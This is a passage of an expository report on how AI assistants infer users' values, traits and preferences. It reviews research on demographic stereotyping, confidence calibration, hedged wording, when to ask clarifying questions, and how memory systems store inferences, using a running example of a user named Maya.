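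When users had not mentioned race but brought up topics stereotypically linked to Asian people, the probe classified them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Gemma 2, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When users asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Indirect questions revealed more, as when a user asked for a story about attending a festival from their own culture and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

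The effect was smaller when users stated their identity, but it didn't always disappear. When users gave their gender and then discussed hobbies associated with a different gender, the probe found the wrong gender in Llama up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma also mentioned the stereotyped gender more often when answering indirect questions. These were demographic traits, so the result doesn't show that a model would override a stated value such as "my career comes first".

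A probe can detect information that has no effect on a model's answers. The speech models in *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) identified gender accurately from a speaker's voice but made limited use of it in recommendations unless the prompt stated it. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested whether internal signals affect answers. They measured how a cue changed a model's internal activity, then removed that change while the model recommended films. In some models and for some groups, this suppressed the cue's influence, so the internal change was partly responsible for that influence. Without this intervention, cues associated with Black people and with children shifted the recommendations of all five models tested, while cues associated with white people shifted none. Telling a model to ignore demographics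 sometimes increased the stereotyping.

Larger commercial models have shown similar effects, at least in older versions. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked seven chatbots to recommend American universities and neighborhoods. Some requests stated the user's race, and others only hinted at it, for example by mentioning volunteering for an organization that serves Black communities. The researchers then asked each chatbot whether race had influenced its answer. For Black users of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the recommended neighborhoods were on average 46.8% Black when the model answered yes and 17.8% when it answered no. When requests gave no cue about race, the figure was 11.3%. As with the self-audits in MirageBench, the answers distinguished strong cases from weak ones, but a "no" did not reliably mean that race had no influence.

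Some of the replies attributed different values to different groups. Users who said they were Hispanic or Asian were more likely to see neighborhoods described as "tight-knit" and "traditional". An assistant that does this might infer from Maya's surname that she visits her parents out of tradition, with no evidence about her own reasons.

Political views are closer to values than race or gender is. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT a user's positions on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination without naming a party, then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often when the user's positions were typically Republican, and "democracy" and "global" more often when they were typically Democratic. The study used only two political personas and analyzed the answers qualitatively,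 so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure its size. The four positions are evidence of a user's politics, so the inference may well have been correct, but neither persona had asked for answers that matched its politics.

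## How to put uncertainty about a person into words

An assistant might estimate a 57% chance that Maya puts family before career and still tell her "You put family first". Chat models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and nothing in that process makes the wording match the estimate. The model assigns each token a probability, but this reflects how well the token continues the text, not whether the finished sentence is true. After the words "What matters most to you is your", a model might give "family" a very high probability just because people often write that.

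DeVilling argues that the people who rate replies during training prefer fluent, complete answers to hedged ones, so models learn to sound sure even when they have little evidence.

Researchers have four main ways to find out how confident a model is. They can read its token probabilities, ask it the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree, ask it to state its confidence as a number, or interpret the hedges in its replies.

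### How well each signal tracks accuracy

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared several confidence signals on the same 99 trivia questions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used a puzzle in which a person described a piece and GPT-4.1 had to pick it out from up to 24 similar ones. This task is closer than trivia to inferring values, because the model has to work out what someone had in mind. AUROC in the table measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

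| Confidence signal | Test | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number given with the answer | Trivia, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Number given in a separate request | Trivia, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Agreement with three repeated answers | Trivia, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Token probability | Puzzle, GPT-4.1 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Token probability, rescaled | Puzzle, GPT-4.1 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
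| Self-reported probability for every piece | Puzzle, GPT-4.1 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The two tests differ too much in difficulty to compare. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 92% of the trivia questions correctly. GPT-4.1 chose the right piece only 53% of the time, but its token probabilities for those choices averaged 97%. Rescaling them with a constant fitted to the known answers removed most of the overconfidence. The self-reported probabilities were about as well calibrated without rescaling, and they don't require access to token probabilities, which the researchers could not obtain for GPT-5 or GPT-5.5.

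Repeated sampling did worst on the trivia because a model can make the same mistake every time. All three extra answers repeated the original error for two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight mistakes and four of the nine made by DeepSeek Flash, the other model tested. Similarly, if an assistant reads Maya's Sunday visits as devotion in ten separate attempts, all ten readings rest on the same two facts about her.

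A model's self-reported confidence depends on how the researcher asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded the request, which changed the models' confidence by 4 to 8 points on average. This moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% threshold, so an assistant that acts only above 80% could treat the same inference differently after a trivial change to its instructions. The ranking of the signals is tentative because there were so few errors to analyze.

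Hedges in ordinary replies are the least consistent signal. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) examined five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. Words such as "certainly" and "maybe" tracked correctness perfectly in some cases and were inversely related to it in others. The paper also cites a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its replies.

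### Confidence about people

Most of these tests used factual questions with an answer key. Meyer and colleagues say their results don't cover subjective advice. A claim about what Maya values is also harder to check than a trivia answer.

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) reports one of the few tests of probability estimates about people. GPT-4.1 estimated the probability that learners would complete each step of a task correctly. Its estimates were 33 percentage points too high on average, and 47 points too high when the model received more context. They barely correlated with the learners' success (0.03, or 0.10 with the extra context). Estimates from separate runs correlated with each other at about 0.77, so anyone who judged them by their consistency would have trusted them far too much. The study tested predictions of performance, not values, but it shows that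 extra information about a person can make a model more overconfident.

In the puzzle experiments, when the researchers made instructions vaguer, the models spread their self-reported probability over more pieces, as they should. But when the researchers added lookalikes to the board, the probabilities hardly spread out, even though the error rate rose from 19% to 50%. Often a model moved its best guess to one of the lookalikes, with almost as much confidence as before. Maya's possible reasons for refusing the promotion resemble lookalikes because they fit the refusal equally well. A model might settle on family and report high confidence even though it could have settled on the city.

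### What readers take a hedge to mean

Even if the assistant's forecast is sound and it tries to express it honestly, Maya may hear a different probability from the one it meant. In the research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. "Probably" is narrower, since it normally means more likely than not, but "you probably put family first" fits a 57% forecast as well as a 95% one.

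Readers also interpret uncertainty words differently depending on what they describe. In one experiment, people took "possible" to indicate a higher probability when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. This may be partly because speakers often soften unwelcome news to be polite. For example, "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" can be a tactful way to say that you did. Similarly, Maya could take "you might be putting your family before your career" as criticism rather than as a guess.

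A number avoids some of this ambiguity, and listeners tend to prefer numbers even though speakers prefer words. But people treat unrounded figures as precise, so telling Maya "57%" would overstate the forecast's precision, since a different assumption about the visits lowers it to 47%. "Roughly even odds, perhaps a little better" is closer to what the assistant knows.

### What users think a model knows

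Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers pick up a model's confidence. They showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, then asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly erred by trusting the answers too much. The models are old, but readers of newer ones also have to judge confidence from the wording alone unless the system displays it.

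In a second experiment, the explanations opened with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Readers adjusted their trust to match. Longer explanations also raised their trust, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then simulated an honest system by keeping only the judgments in which the wording had matched the model's confidence. Readers' trust was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, though, their own final answers were no more accurate, probably because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted. Maya knows more about herself, so if the assistant admits that it is guessing about the promotion, she can usually supply the real reason. Still, people sometimes defer to a fluent account of themselves, like the student in Yun and colleagues'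 study who began to doubt his own answer.

Poelitz and colleagues tested whether hedges help people reject mistakes. They showed recordings of the puzzle to 167 people who could not see which piece the model had placed, and asked them whether they would accept each placement. The researchers varied only the model's message.

| Message | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
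| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With the description, and hedges on about half of the wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| With the description, and hedges whenever the model reported high uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |

The original messages gave people almost no way to notice an error. A precise description alone helped, because people could compare it with the piece they had in mind. Well-placed hedges helped further, but the researchers had to use the correct answers to place them, which no working system could do. When the researchers instead placed hedges using the model's self-reported confidence, which in this study was no better than chance at telling right placements from wrong ones, people rejected many more right placements and did worse overall than people who saw only the description.

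### Assured wording and constant hedging

DeVilling argues that a calibrated model can still mislead, which is easiest to see when several explanations compete. A student asks what caused the collapse of Bronze Age civilizations. The model gives a 40% probability to invasion by the Sea Peoples, 30% to climate change, 20% to the breakdown of economic and political systems, and the rest to other theories, but it replies that the Sea Peoples caused the collapse. Its probabilities might prove accurate over hundreds of such questions, but the student still comes away more certain than those probabilities justify. Telling Maya "You put family first" misleads her in the same way, because it omits the 43% probability that she had another reason.

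DeVilling proposes a ratio to describe the goal, dividing the confidence a reply expresses by the strength of its evidence. A ratio far above 1 indicates overreach, and one far below 1 indicates too much diffidence. DeVilling admits that measuring the strength of evidence is still an open problem, so the ratio can't yet be used to score real replies. The argument also assumes that the internal probabilities are good. If the forecast behind an inference about Maya is wrong, better wording won't correct it.

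An assistant can also hedge too much. If every sentence in Maya's profile begins with "you may", she can't use the hedges to tell which claims are weak. Ulmer and colleagues point out that speakers also hedge to avoid blame for being wrong, and an assistant that never commits to a claim is hard to correct. Users can also find constant hedging tiresome. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant cut both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback.

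In the puzzle study, people accepted far too many errors when the model expressed no doubt, but poorly placed hedges made them reject good work. Hedges are useful to the extent that they appear more often on false claims than on true ones.

### Matching the words to the number

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, developed a way to choose wording that fits a corrected probability. They represent a hedge as a range of readings instead of a single number, because different readers hear different probabilities in it. Their system first estimates how confident a draft reply sounds, on average, and how much readers would disagree about it. It then corrects the average with a formula fitted to earlier replies that were known to be right or wrong:

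ln(q / (1 − q)) = w × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

Here p is how confident the draft sounds, q is the corrected probability, and w and b come from the earlier replies. Suppose a draft sounds 90% sure, w is 0.5 and b is −0.8. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 2.20 − 0.8, or 0.30, which makes q 57%. The system searches a list of hedges for those that readers would take to mean about 57%, with a similar amount of disagreement. A language model then rewrites the draft using those hedges.

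In tests with five open models on three sets of factual questions, this improved calibration by up to 58%. But language models, not people, rated how confident each hedge sounds. Fitting the correction for inferred values would also require many claims about real users, along with those users' own answers.

### The parts of a good report

A report of an inferred value can contain six parts. Together they let the user check the reasoning as well as the conclusion. Here is how the assistant might report its 57% forecast to Maya:

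| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| What she said | "You told me that you turned down a promotion in another city and that you visit your parents on Sundays." |
| What the assistant infers | "My guess is that you put family before career," |
| The supporting evidence | "mainly because of the visits, since people turn down jobs for all sorts of reasons." |
| Confidence | "It's only slightly more likely than not." |
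| A live alternative | "You may just have disliked the city, or not wanted to manage people." |
| An opening to correct it | "What was the main reason?" |

If the assistant separates Maya's words from its inference, she won't think that she once said "family comes first". Naming the evidence helps her in the same way the precise description helped in the puzzle study, because she can see at once if the assistant has misunderstood the visits. The assistant should name the evidence that supports the claim, which here is the visits and not the refusal.

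The assistant should offer an alternative that it considers plausible and that would change its advice. If Maya disliked only that city, a job in another city might suit her. The question at the end is pointless if the assistant ignores her reply.

Including all six parts in every reply would be too much, and Steyvers and colleagues' result on length suggests a long justification could make a weak inference seem stronger. When Maya asks for help with the recruiter, the assistant could shorten the report: "I'm guessing you'd rather stay near your parents, but you may have turned down the last job for another reason. What was it?"

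Suppose Maya accepts a management job near home, which raised the forecast to 70% in the earlier example. She then turns down a job without management duties in a city she loves. If that refusal is 80% likely when she puts family first and 10% likely under each of the other explanations, the forecast rises to 95%. The assistant can now be more direct: "You've turned down two jobs in other cities, including one you love, and taken one near home. I'm fairly confident you put family before career, unless something else keeps you here, such as a partner. Have I got that right?"

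"You put family first" would still be too strong. Even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, the claim would be false for one in 20 users with a 95% forecast. The 95% also covers only the three explanations that the assistant considered, so the report mentions a fourth.

A hedge can also remove the content of a claim without conveying any doubt about it. "Family may be important to you in some ways" is true of almost everyone, so the assistant could have written it before Maya mentioned her parents or her job. It also doesn't show whether the assistant is 57% or 95% confident. The claim it replaced was specific enough to be wrong, so Maya could have corrected it.

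### OpenAI's and Anthropic's written guidance

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's October 2026 announcement of the current version, says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part called "consider context carefully" covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. Under the Spec, honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about.

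Earlier versions dealt with assumptions more directly. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (Mowshowitz) lists two guidelines from the February 2025 version, one on stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions when appropriate, and another on expressing uncertainty. Guidelines had the lowest authority in that document. That October, OpenAI (2025) told its assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about a user's intent and goals. By that standard, turning down the recruiter on Maya's behalf would require more care than mentioning a guess about her family.

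Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the current version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. Maya's case is difficult because the most likely explanation is only slightly more likely than not to be correct.

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is, and to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. If Maya asked only for a polite reply to the recruiter, it would be too liberal to assume she wanted to refuse.

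## When to act on an inference, ask, confirm or hedge

Maya's assistant estimates a 57% chance that she puts family before career. Suppose she asks it for a shortlist from the recruiter's long list of openings. The assistant could leave out every distant job, hedge by including both nearby and distant ones, or ask her first. The best choice depends on that probability and on how much a mistake would harm her or a question would inconvenience her.

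### The expected value of each choice

We can give each outcome an invented score for how useful it is to Maya. A list of only local jobs scores 10 if she puts family first. If she doesn't, it scores −20, because she never sees the jobs she would have wanted. A mixed list scores 6 either way, since it contains the right jobs among others that don't interest her. If the assistant asks and gets a true answer, it can show the right list and score 10, less a deduction for the time and patience the question takes.

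The expected value of a choice is the average of its scores, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability that Maya puts family first:

value of showing only local jobs = 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

| Choice | Forecast of 57% | Forecast of 91% | Forecast of 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show only local jobs | −2.9 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| Show local and distant jobs | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ask first, at a cost of 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
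| Ask first, at a cost of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a forecast of 57%, showing only local jobs is the worst choice, even though the inference behind it is more likely right than wrong. If the penalty for asking a question is 1, asking is best until the forecast passes about 97%. If Maya is in a hurry and the penalty is 5, the mixed list is better than asking, and the local list is best when the forecast is above about 87%.

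These thresholds depend on the scores, so no single level of confidence justifies acting in every case. If a wrong list scored −2 instead of −20, as it might for films, the 87% threshold would fall to 67%.

The forecast doesn't have to be exact, since the assistant's best choice is the same at 47%. But overconfidence can change the choice. Counting four visits as four separate clues raised the forecast to 91%. If asking a question reduces the value by 5, an assistant that made this mistake would leave out the distant jobs, calculating an expected value of 7.3 when the correct one is −2.9.

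### Choosing a question by information gain

If the assistant decides to ask, it also has to choose a question. A standard method is to pick the question with the highest expected information gain, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty, measured as entropy in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit if yes and no are equally likely, and 0 bits if the answer is certain.

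information gain = uncertainty about her answer − average uncertainty about her answer if her reason were known

The second term removes uncertainty unrelated to Maya's reason for refusing the promotion. The table applies the formula to her three possible reasons, using the 57%, 21% and 21% forecasts and the invented likelihoods from earlier sections.

| Question | Uncertainty about her answer | Uncertainty if her reason were known | Information gain |
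|---|---|---|---|
| Would you take a job in a city you love, without managing anyone? | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.386 |
| Would you take a management job near home? | 0.985 | 0.793 | 0.192 |
| Do you prefer tea or coffee? | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

The assistant can't predict whether Maya prefers tea or coffee, but her answer would reveal nothing about why she refused the job. The question about a city she loves is the best of the three because her likely answer depends most on her reason for refusing.

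*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to language models. The method first has a model list varied hypotheses about what it is trying to find out, then discards those that contradict earlier answers. The check is needed because models often fail to account for those answers. In one game, GPT-4o mini proposed Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after an answer had established that the mystery person was male. The model then writes several candidate questions and estimates how likely each answer would be under each hypothesis. The method uses these estimates to calculate each question's information gain and asks the question with the highest.

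The researchers tested it on 20 Questions, in which the player identifies a hidden target by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. There were 100 targets in each of three categories. These are GPT-4o's success rates:

| Rule for choosing the next question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes one question directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| The model picks from a list of candidates | 70% | 50% | 42% |
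| Most uncertain answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Highest information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Choosing questions by information gain raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points across all models and categories, compared with writing questions directly. The third rule omits the second term of the formula, so it can waste turns on questions like the one about tea or coffee.

In a second experiment, models asked 200 simulated users five multiple-choice questions each and then recommended ten films. Choosing questions by information gain again led to better-rated recommendations, but writing questions directly came closer than it had in the guessing game. The model that played the users also rated the recommendations, so the result doesn't show that real viewers would notice a difference.

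BED-LLM treats all hypotheses that pass its check as equally likely. It would give each of Maya's three reasons a 33% probability, because all of them fit her refusal. That may be good enough for choosing a question, but not for deciding whether to act, since the expected values depend on the forecast.

### The value of information

A question can be informative but not worth asking. The calculation for Maya assumed that her answer would be true. Suppose instead that it would be right only 80% of the time, which is about how often people gave the same judgment when they judged the same chatbot replies again after three days. Suppose also that a list of only distant jobs would score 10 if she puts career first and −20 if she doesn't.

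The forecast rises from 57% to 84% if Maya says that family comes first, and falls to 25% if she says career. The expected information gain is about 0.27 bits. But 84% is still below the 87% needed to justify the local list, and 25% is not low enough to justify the distant one. The assistant would show the mixed list whatever she said, so asking would only lose her a point. With these scores, a question that loses her a point is worth asking only if her answer would be right more than 90% of the time.

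The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning an answer before acting. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide whether an assistant should ask the user a question. The paper's method, REVOIR, uses a language model to generate several things the user might want and score how well each fits the conversation. For each candidate question, it simulates the user's answer, works out what the assistant would do next and estimates how well that would serve the user. The assistant asks the best question only if the expected improvement over acting immediately is greater than a penalty for asking.

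In one test, an assistant did household cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. With examples of other users' preferences to draw on, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked.

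In another test, on ambiguous factual questions, a version of REVOIR that maximized information gain gave answers of similar quality. But with GPT-5.4 mini, that version and a related method needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. Having the model think for longer didn't replace the calculation, since at higher reasoning settings GPT-5.4 mini asked very few questions and its answers did not consistently improve.

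All the users in these tests were language models. REVOIR also evaluates only one question at a time, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only in combination with another.

### Acting first and accepting corrections

REVOIR also accounts for corrections a user may make after the assistant acts. When the factual test allowed corrections, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total (questions plus corrections), while the other methods needed more.

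Corrections change the calculation for Maya too. Suppose the assistant shows only local jobs but tells her that it has left out distant ones. If she wants those, she asks for them and gets the right list, but having to correct the assistant lowers the value to her from 10 to 8. The inference is right 57% of the time, so acting first is worth about 9.1 on average. Asking first is worth slightly less, 9, because answering a question takes 1 off the value every time, while a correction takes off 2 only when the assistant is wrong.

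This works only if she notices the omission. If she overlooks it half the time, the value of acting first falls to 3.1.

REVOIR builds on assistance games, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in 2016. In an assistance game, a person and a machine both work toward the person's goals, but only the person knows what those goals are. Deferring to the person, by asking questions and accepting corrections, therefore helps the machine do what the person wants. It helps less as the machine becomes more certain. In Maya's case, if the penalty for asking is 1, asking is no longer worthwhile once the forecast passes 97%. Deference is therefore only as reliable as the forecast, because an assistant that wrongly reaches 99% will not check.

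### Answers that vary and moral views

Asking is most useful when the uncertainty is epistemic. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, apply this idea to assistants that act without waiting for a request, such as one that closes the blinds in the afternoon. Their paper is an argument and reports no experiment. They suggest that an assistant ask about the user's general preference if its forecast comes mostly from other people's habits. If it knows that preference but not the present situation, a question such as "Are you working on the screen right now?" is more useful.

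If a person's choices still vary after much observation, An and colleagues would have the assistant stop looking for a single preference. It could alternate between acceptable options or choose the easiest one to reverse, and ask only when a lot is at stake. If Maya sides with her family six times in ten, asking her could still settle today's shortlist, but it would not establish what she will want next month.

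Moral views create further difficulties for active learning, in which a system chooses each question based on earlier answers. Keswani and colleagues compared two active learning methods with random questions in simulations of people choosing between pairs of cases, like the kidney patients described earlier. One method picked the pair closest to a tie under its current model. The other, a Bayesian method, picked the pair with the highest expected information gain.

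Active learning can perform poorly when a person changes their mind, because it uses earlier answers to choose later questions. When the simulated people weighed five features of each case, the Bayesian method recovered from a change and began to outperform random questions within about 20 further comparisons. With ten features and completely new priorities, both active methods did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse.

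Active learning also helped less as the simulated people's reasoning departed further from the system's model of it. The system's model added up weighted features, but some simulated people followed if-then rules, such as giving a patient priority only above a certain age, and others relied on facts that the system didn't have.

The effect of noise depended on its source. When people's priorities stayed fixed and they only made mistakes in their answers, the Bayesian method kept its advantage even with a lot of noise, while the method that looked for near ties lost its advantage as noise increased. When the priorities themselves varied from one question to the next, neither active method was much better than random questions unless the variation was small.

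These were simulations, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that active learning can still work when instability is mild and the model roughly fits. Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study suggests that real instability on hard cases is not negligible. An assistant could guard against instability by repeating an early question later. If Maya's first answers were all about her parents, the assistant might then notice that she had started to care more about pay.

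### What people prefer when a preference is uncertain

Researchers at Meta and the University of Southern California studied when people want an assistant to act on what it remembers. Their paper, *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, calls a preference established if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, uncertain if the evidence is ambiguous or incomplete, and revised if newer evidence has replaced it. For example, a user's preference for savory food is established when she states it, uncertain when she later mentions exploring local bakeries, and revised when she says she has come to enjoy something sweet.

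The researchers showed people 500 dialogues in five languages and had them choose among replies that used different strategies. Three people judged each dialogue.

| Strategy | What the assistant does | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Acts on the preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Elicit | Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Confirm | Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
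| Hedge | Offers options without committing to one | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Recalibrate | Drops the old preference in light of new evidence | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

When a preference was established, people wanted the assistant to use it without checking. When it was uncertain, they rarely wanted that and split almost evenly among asking, confirming and hedging, so the researchers counted all three as appropriate. For revised preferences, the researchers accepted every strategy except using the preference without checking.

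They then tested eight models on about 25,000 turns of conversation with 250 simulated users. In one version, a model picked from four replies, two of which used an appropriate strategy, so guessing would succeed half the time. In the other, it wrote its own reply, and a panel of language models identified the main strategy.

| State of the preference | Appropriate when picking a reply | Appropriate when writing a reply |
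|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.3% | 83.1% |
| Uncertain | 82.4% | 36.9% |
| Revised | 83.5% | 47.9% |

The models could usually recognize a good reply but often failed to write one. They followed a strategy 95% of the time when the prompt named it, but when they had to choose one themselves, they mostly acted on the remembered preference. This was the main strategy in 59% of replies when the preference was uncertain and 52% when it had been revised. The best model, GPT-5.4, replied appropriately in only 62% of the uncertain cases and 68% of the revised ones.

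Many replies combined strategies, for instance by acting on a preference and also asking a question. Counting a reply as appropriate if it contains any appropriate strategy raises the rates to 49.1% for uncertain preferences and 57.4% for revised ones, still far below the 90.0% for established preferences.

The researchers tried five techniques at the time of use to help models decide when to ask, but none worked consistently. Instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning tended to make models more cautious in all cases. Worked examples improved results by 4.7 points for revised preferences but worsened them by 3.4 points for established ones. Giving a model a correct summary of which preferences were established, uncertain or revised had almost no effect.

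The researchers then examined the internal activity of four open models. From this activity, a simple classifier could identify the state of the preference 80.5% of the time (33.3% by chance), but the models seemed to make little use of this information when choosing a strategy. Ordinary training on the task raised the share of appropriate replies from 48.0% to 55.5%. Adding a reward for matching the model's internal choice of strategy to people's choices raised it to 65.5%. The share of replies that a simulated user accepted rose less, from 43.5% to 48.0%, so choosing a better strategy did not guarantee a satisfactory reply.

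The study covered preferences about things like hotels, restaurants and conversational style, not values. Its three labels don't account for the probability that an inference is right or how bad a mistake would be. By its standard, acting on an uncertain preference is always inappropriate, even though acting sometimes has the higher expected value, for instance when a film suggestion is easy to ignore. Its measure, "strategy calibration", doesn't test whether probabilities are calibrated.

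### The costs of asking

People often like an assistant to check with them. Participants in the user study in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) favored replies that kept them in control, such as by asking before acting. But assistants can ask unnecessary questions while failing to ask necessary ones. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that carry out tasks on a phone, and distinguishes details that an agent could find in the user's history from those that only the user can supply. Agents asked for at most 44.3% of the details that only the user knew, yet between 23% and 40% of the questions they asked were unnecessary. An and colleagues suggest letting users set an "asking budget" or postpone questions.

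Questions can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half received a chatbot's recommendation directly, and the others first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. In one case, the user wanted to install a smart lock personally and needed it installed within a week. The chatbot chose a lock that the user could install but that would take two weeks to arrive.

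| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also accepted faulty recommendations more often when the fault concerned a topic they had answered a question about (60%) than when it concerned something else (43%). The recommendations fitted their answers, so part of the effect may come from seeing their preferences in the text rather than from the questions. Either way, if the assistant asks Maya about her family and then lists local jobs, she may be less likely to notice that some pay less than she said she needed.

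A badly worded question can also produce misleading evidence. Suppose the assistant asks, "What matters more to you in your next job, being near your family or advancing your career?" If Maya would answer "family" 95% of the time when she puts family first and 10% of the time when she doesn't, that answer raises the forecast from 57% to 93%. If the assistant instead asks, "You'd rather stay near your parents, wouldn't you?", she might say yes 95% of the time if she puts family first, but also 60% of the time if she doesn't, because agreeing is easy and disagreeing may feel disloyal. Her yes raises the forecast only to 68%.

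An assistant that treated both answers as equally good evidence would be 93% sure after the leading question and would show her only local jobs. At the correct forecast of 68%, that list has an expected value of 0.3, compared with 6 for the mixed list. Confirming carries more of this risk than eliciting, because a request for confirmation contains the assistant's guess.

Starting with a broader question reduces the risk. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask film viewers about general tastes, such as genres, before details, such as favorite directors. They wanted the questions to follow a natural order, but this order also lets people answer before they hear a suggestion. Maya's assistant could begin with "What matters most to you in your next job?" and ask about her parents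 only if she mentions them or leaves the matter unclear.

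## How stored inferences go stale or are used in the wrong place

Maya's assistant may save what she says about her next job, along with its own guesses about her, and use both months later. By then, an entry may be out of date or irrelevant to her question.

### From a conversation to a stored entry

Assistant memory usually works in four steps. First, a language model picks out statements in a conversation that seem worth keeping. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that ChatGPT can do this after each message, while Claude does it at the end of a session. Second, the system stores the statements, typically as plain text. Third, when Maya starts a new conversation, the system selects which statements to use. Many assistants use all of them, while others retrieve only those closest in meaning to her question. Finally, the system inserts the selected statements into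 the prompt before her question.

The model that answers Maya therefore receives only the entry. If the extraction step saved "puts family before career" without the 57%, the later model cannot recover that figure.

### How a guess becomes a fact

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested how extraction into memory changes tentative remarks. In the main scenario, an agent decides who may use a computer system. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, always rewrote a hedged remark that Alice had been promoted as a flat statement that she was an administrator, while a simple store that kept the original wording never did.

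Kwon then gave five models the same false claim in different words and measured how often they wrongly granted access.

| Wording of the entry | Requests wrongly granted, range across models |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% |
| The same claim, attributed to a user | 47–81% |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0–40% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0–1% |

The hedge mattered far more than the source. These are small, hand-built scenarios from one researcher, so the percentages don't estimate how often real assistants make such mistakes. But the same rewriting could easily happen to a guess about Maya. An assistant that reads "puts family before career" as a fact would show her only local jobs, which is the worst choice when the true forecast is 57%.

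Losing the source causes a different error. If Maya mentions her Sunday visits again next month and the entry doesn't record that it was based on them, the assistant may count them twice as evidence. According to a comparison in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), Mem0 loses an entry's source when it updates the entry and Memobase deletes sources, while Supermemory and Hindsight keep them.

### Entries that are no longer true

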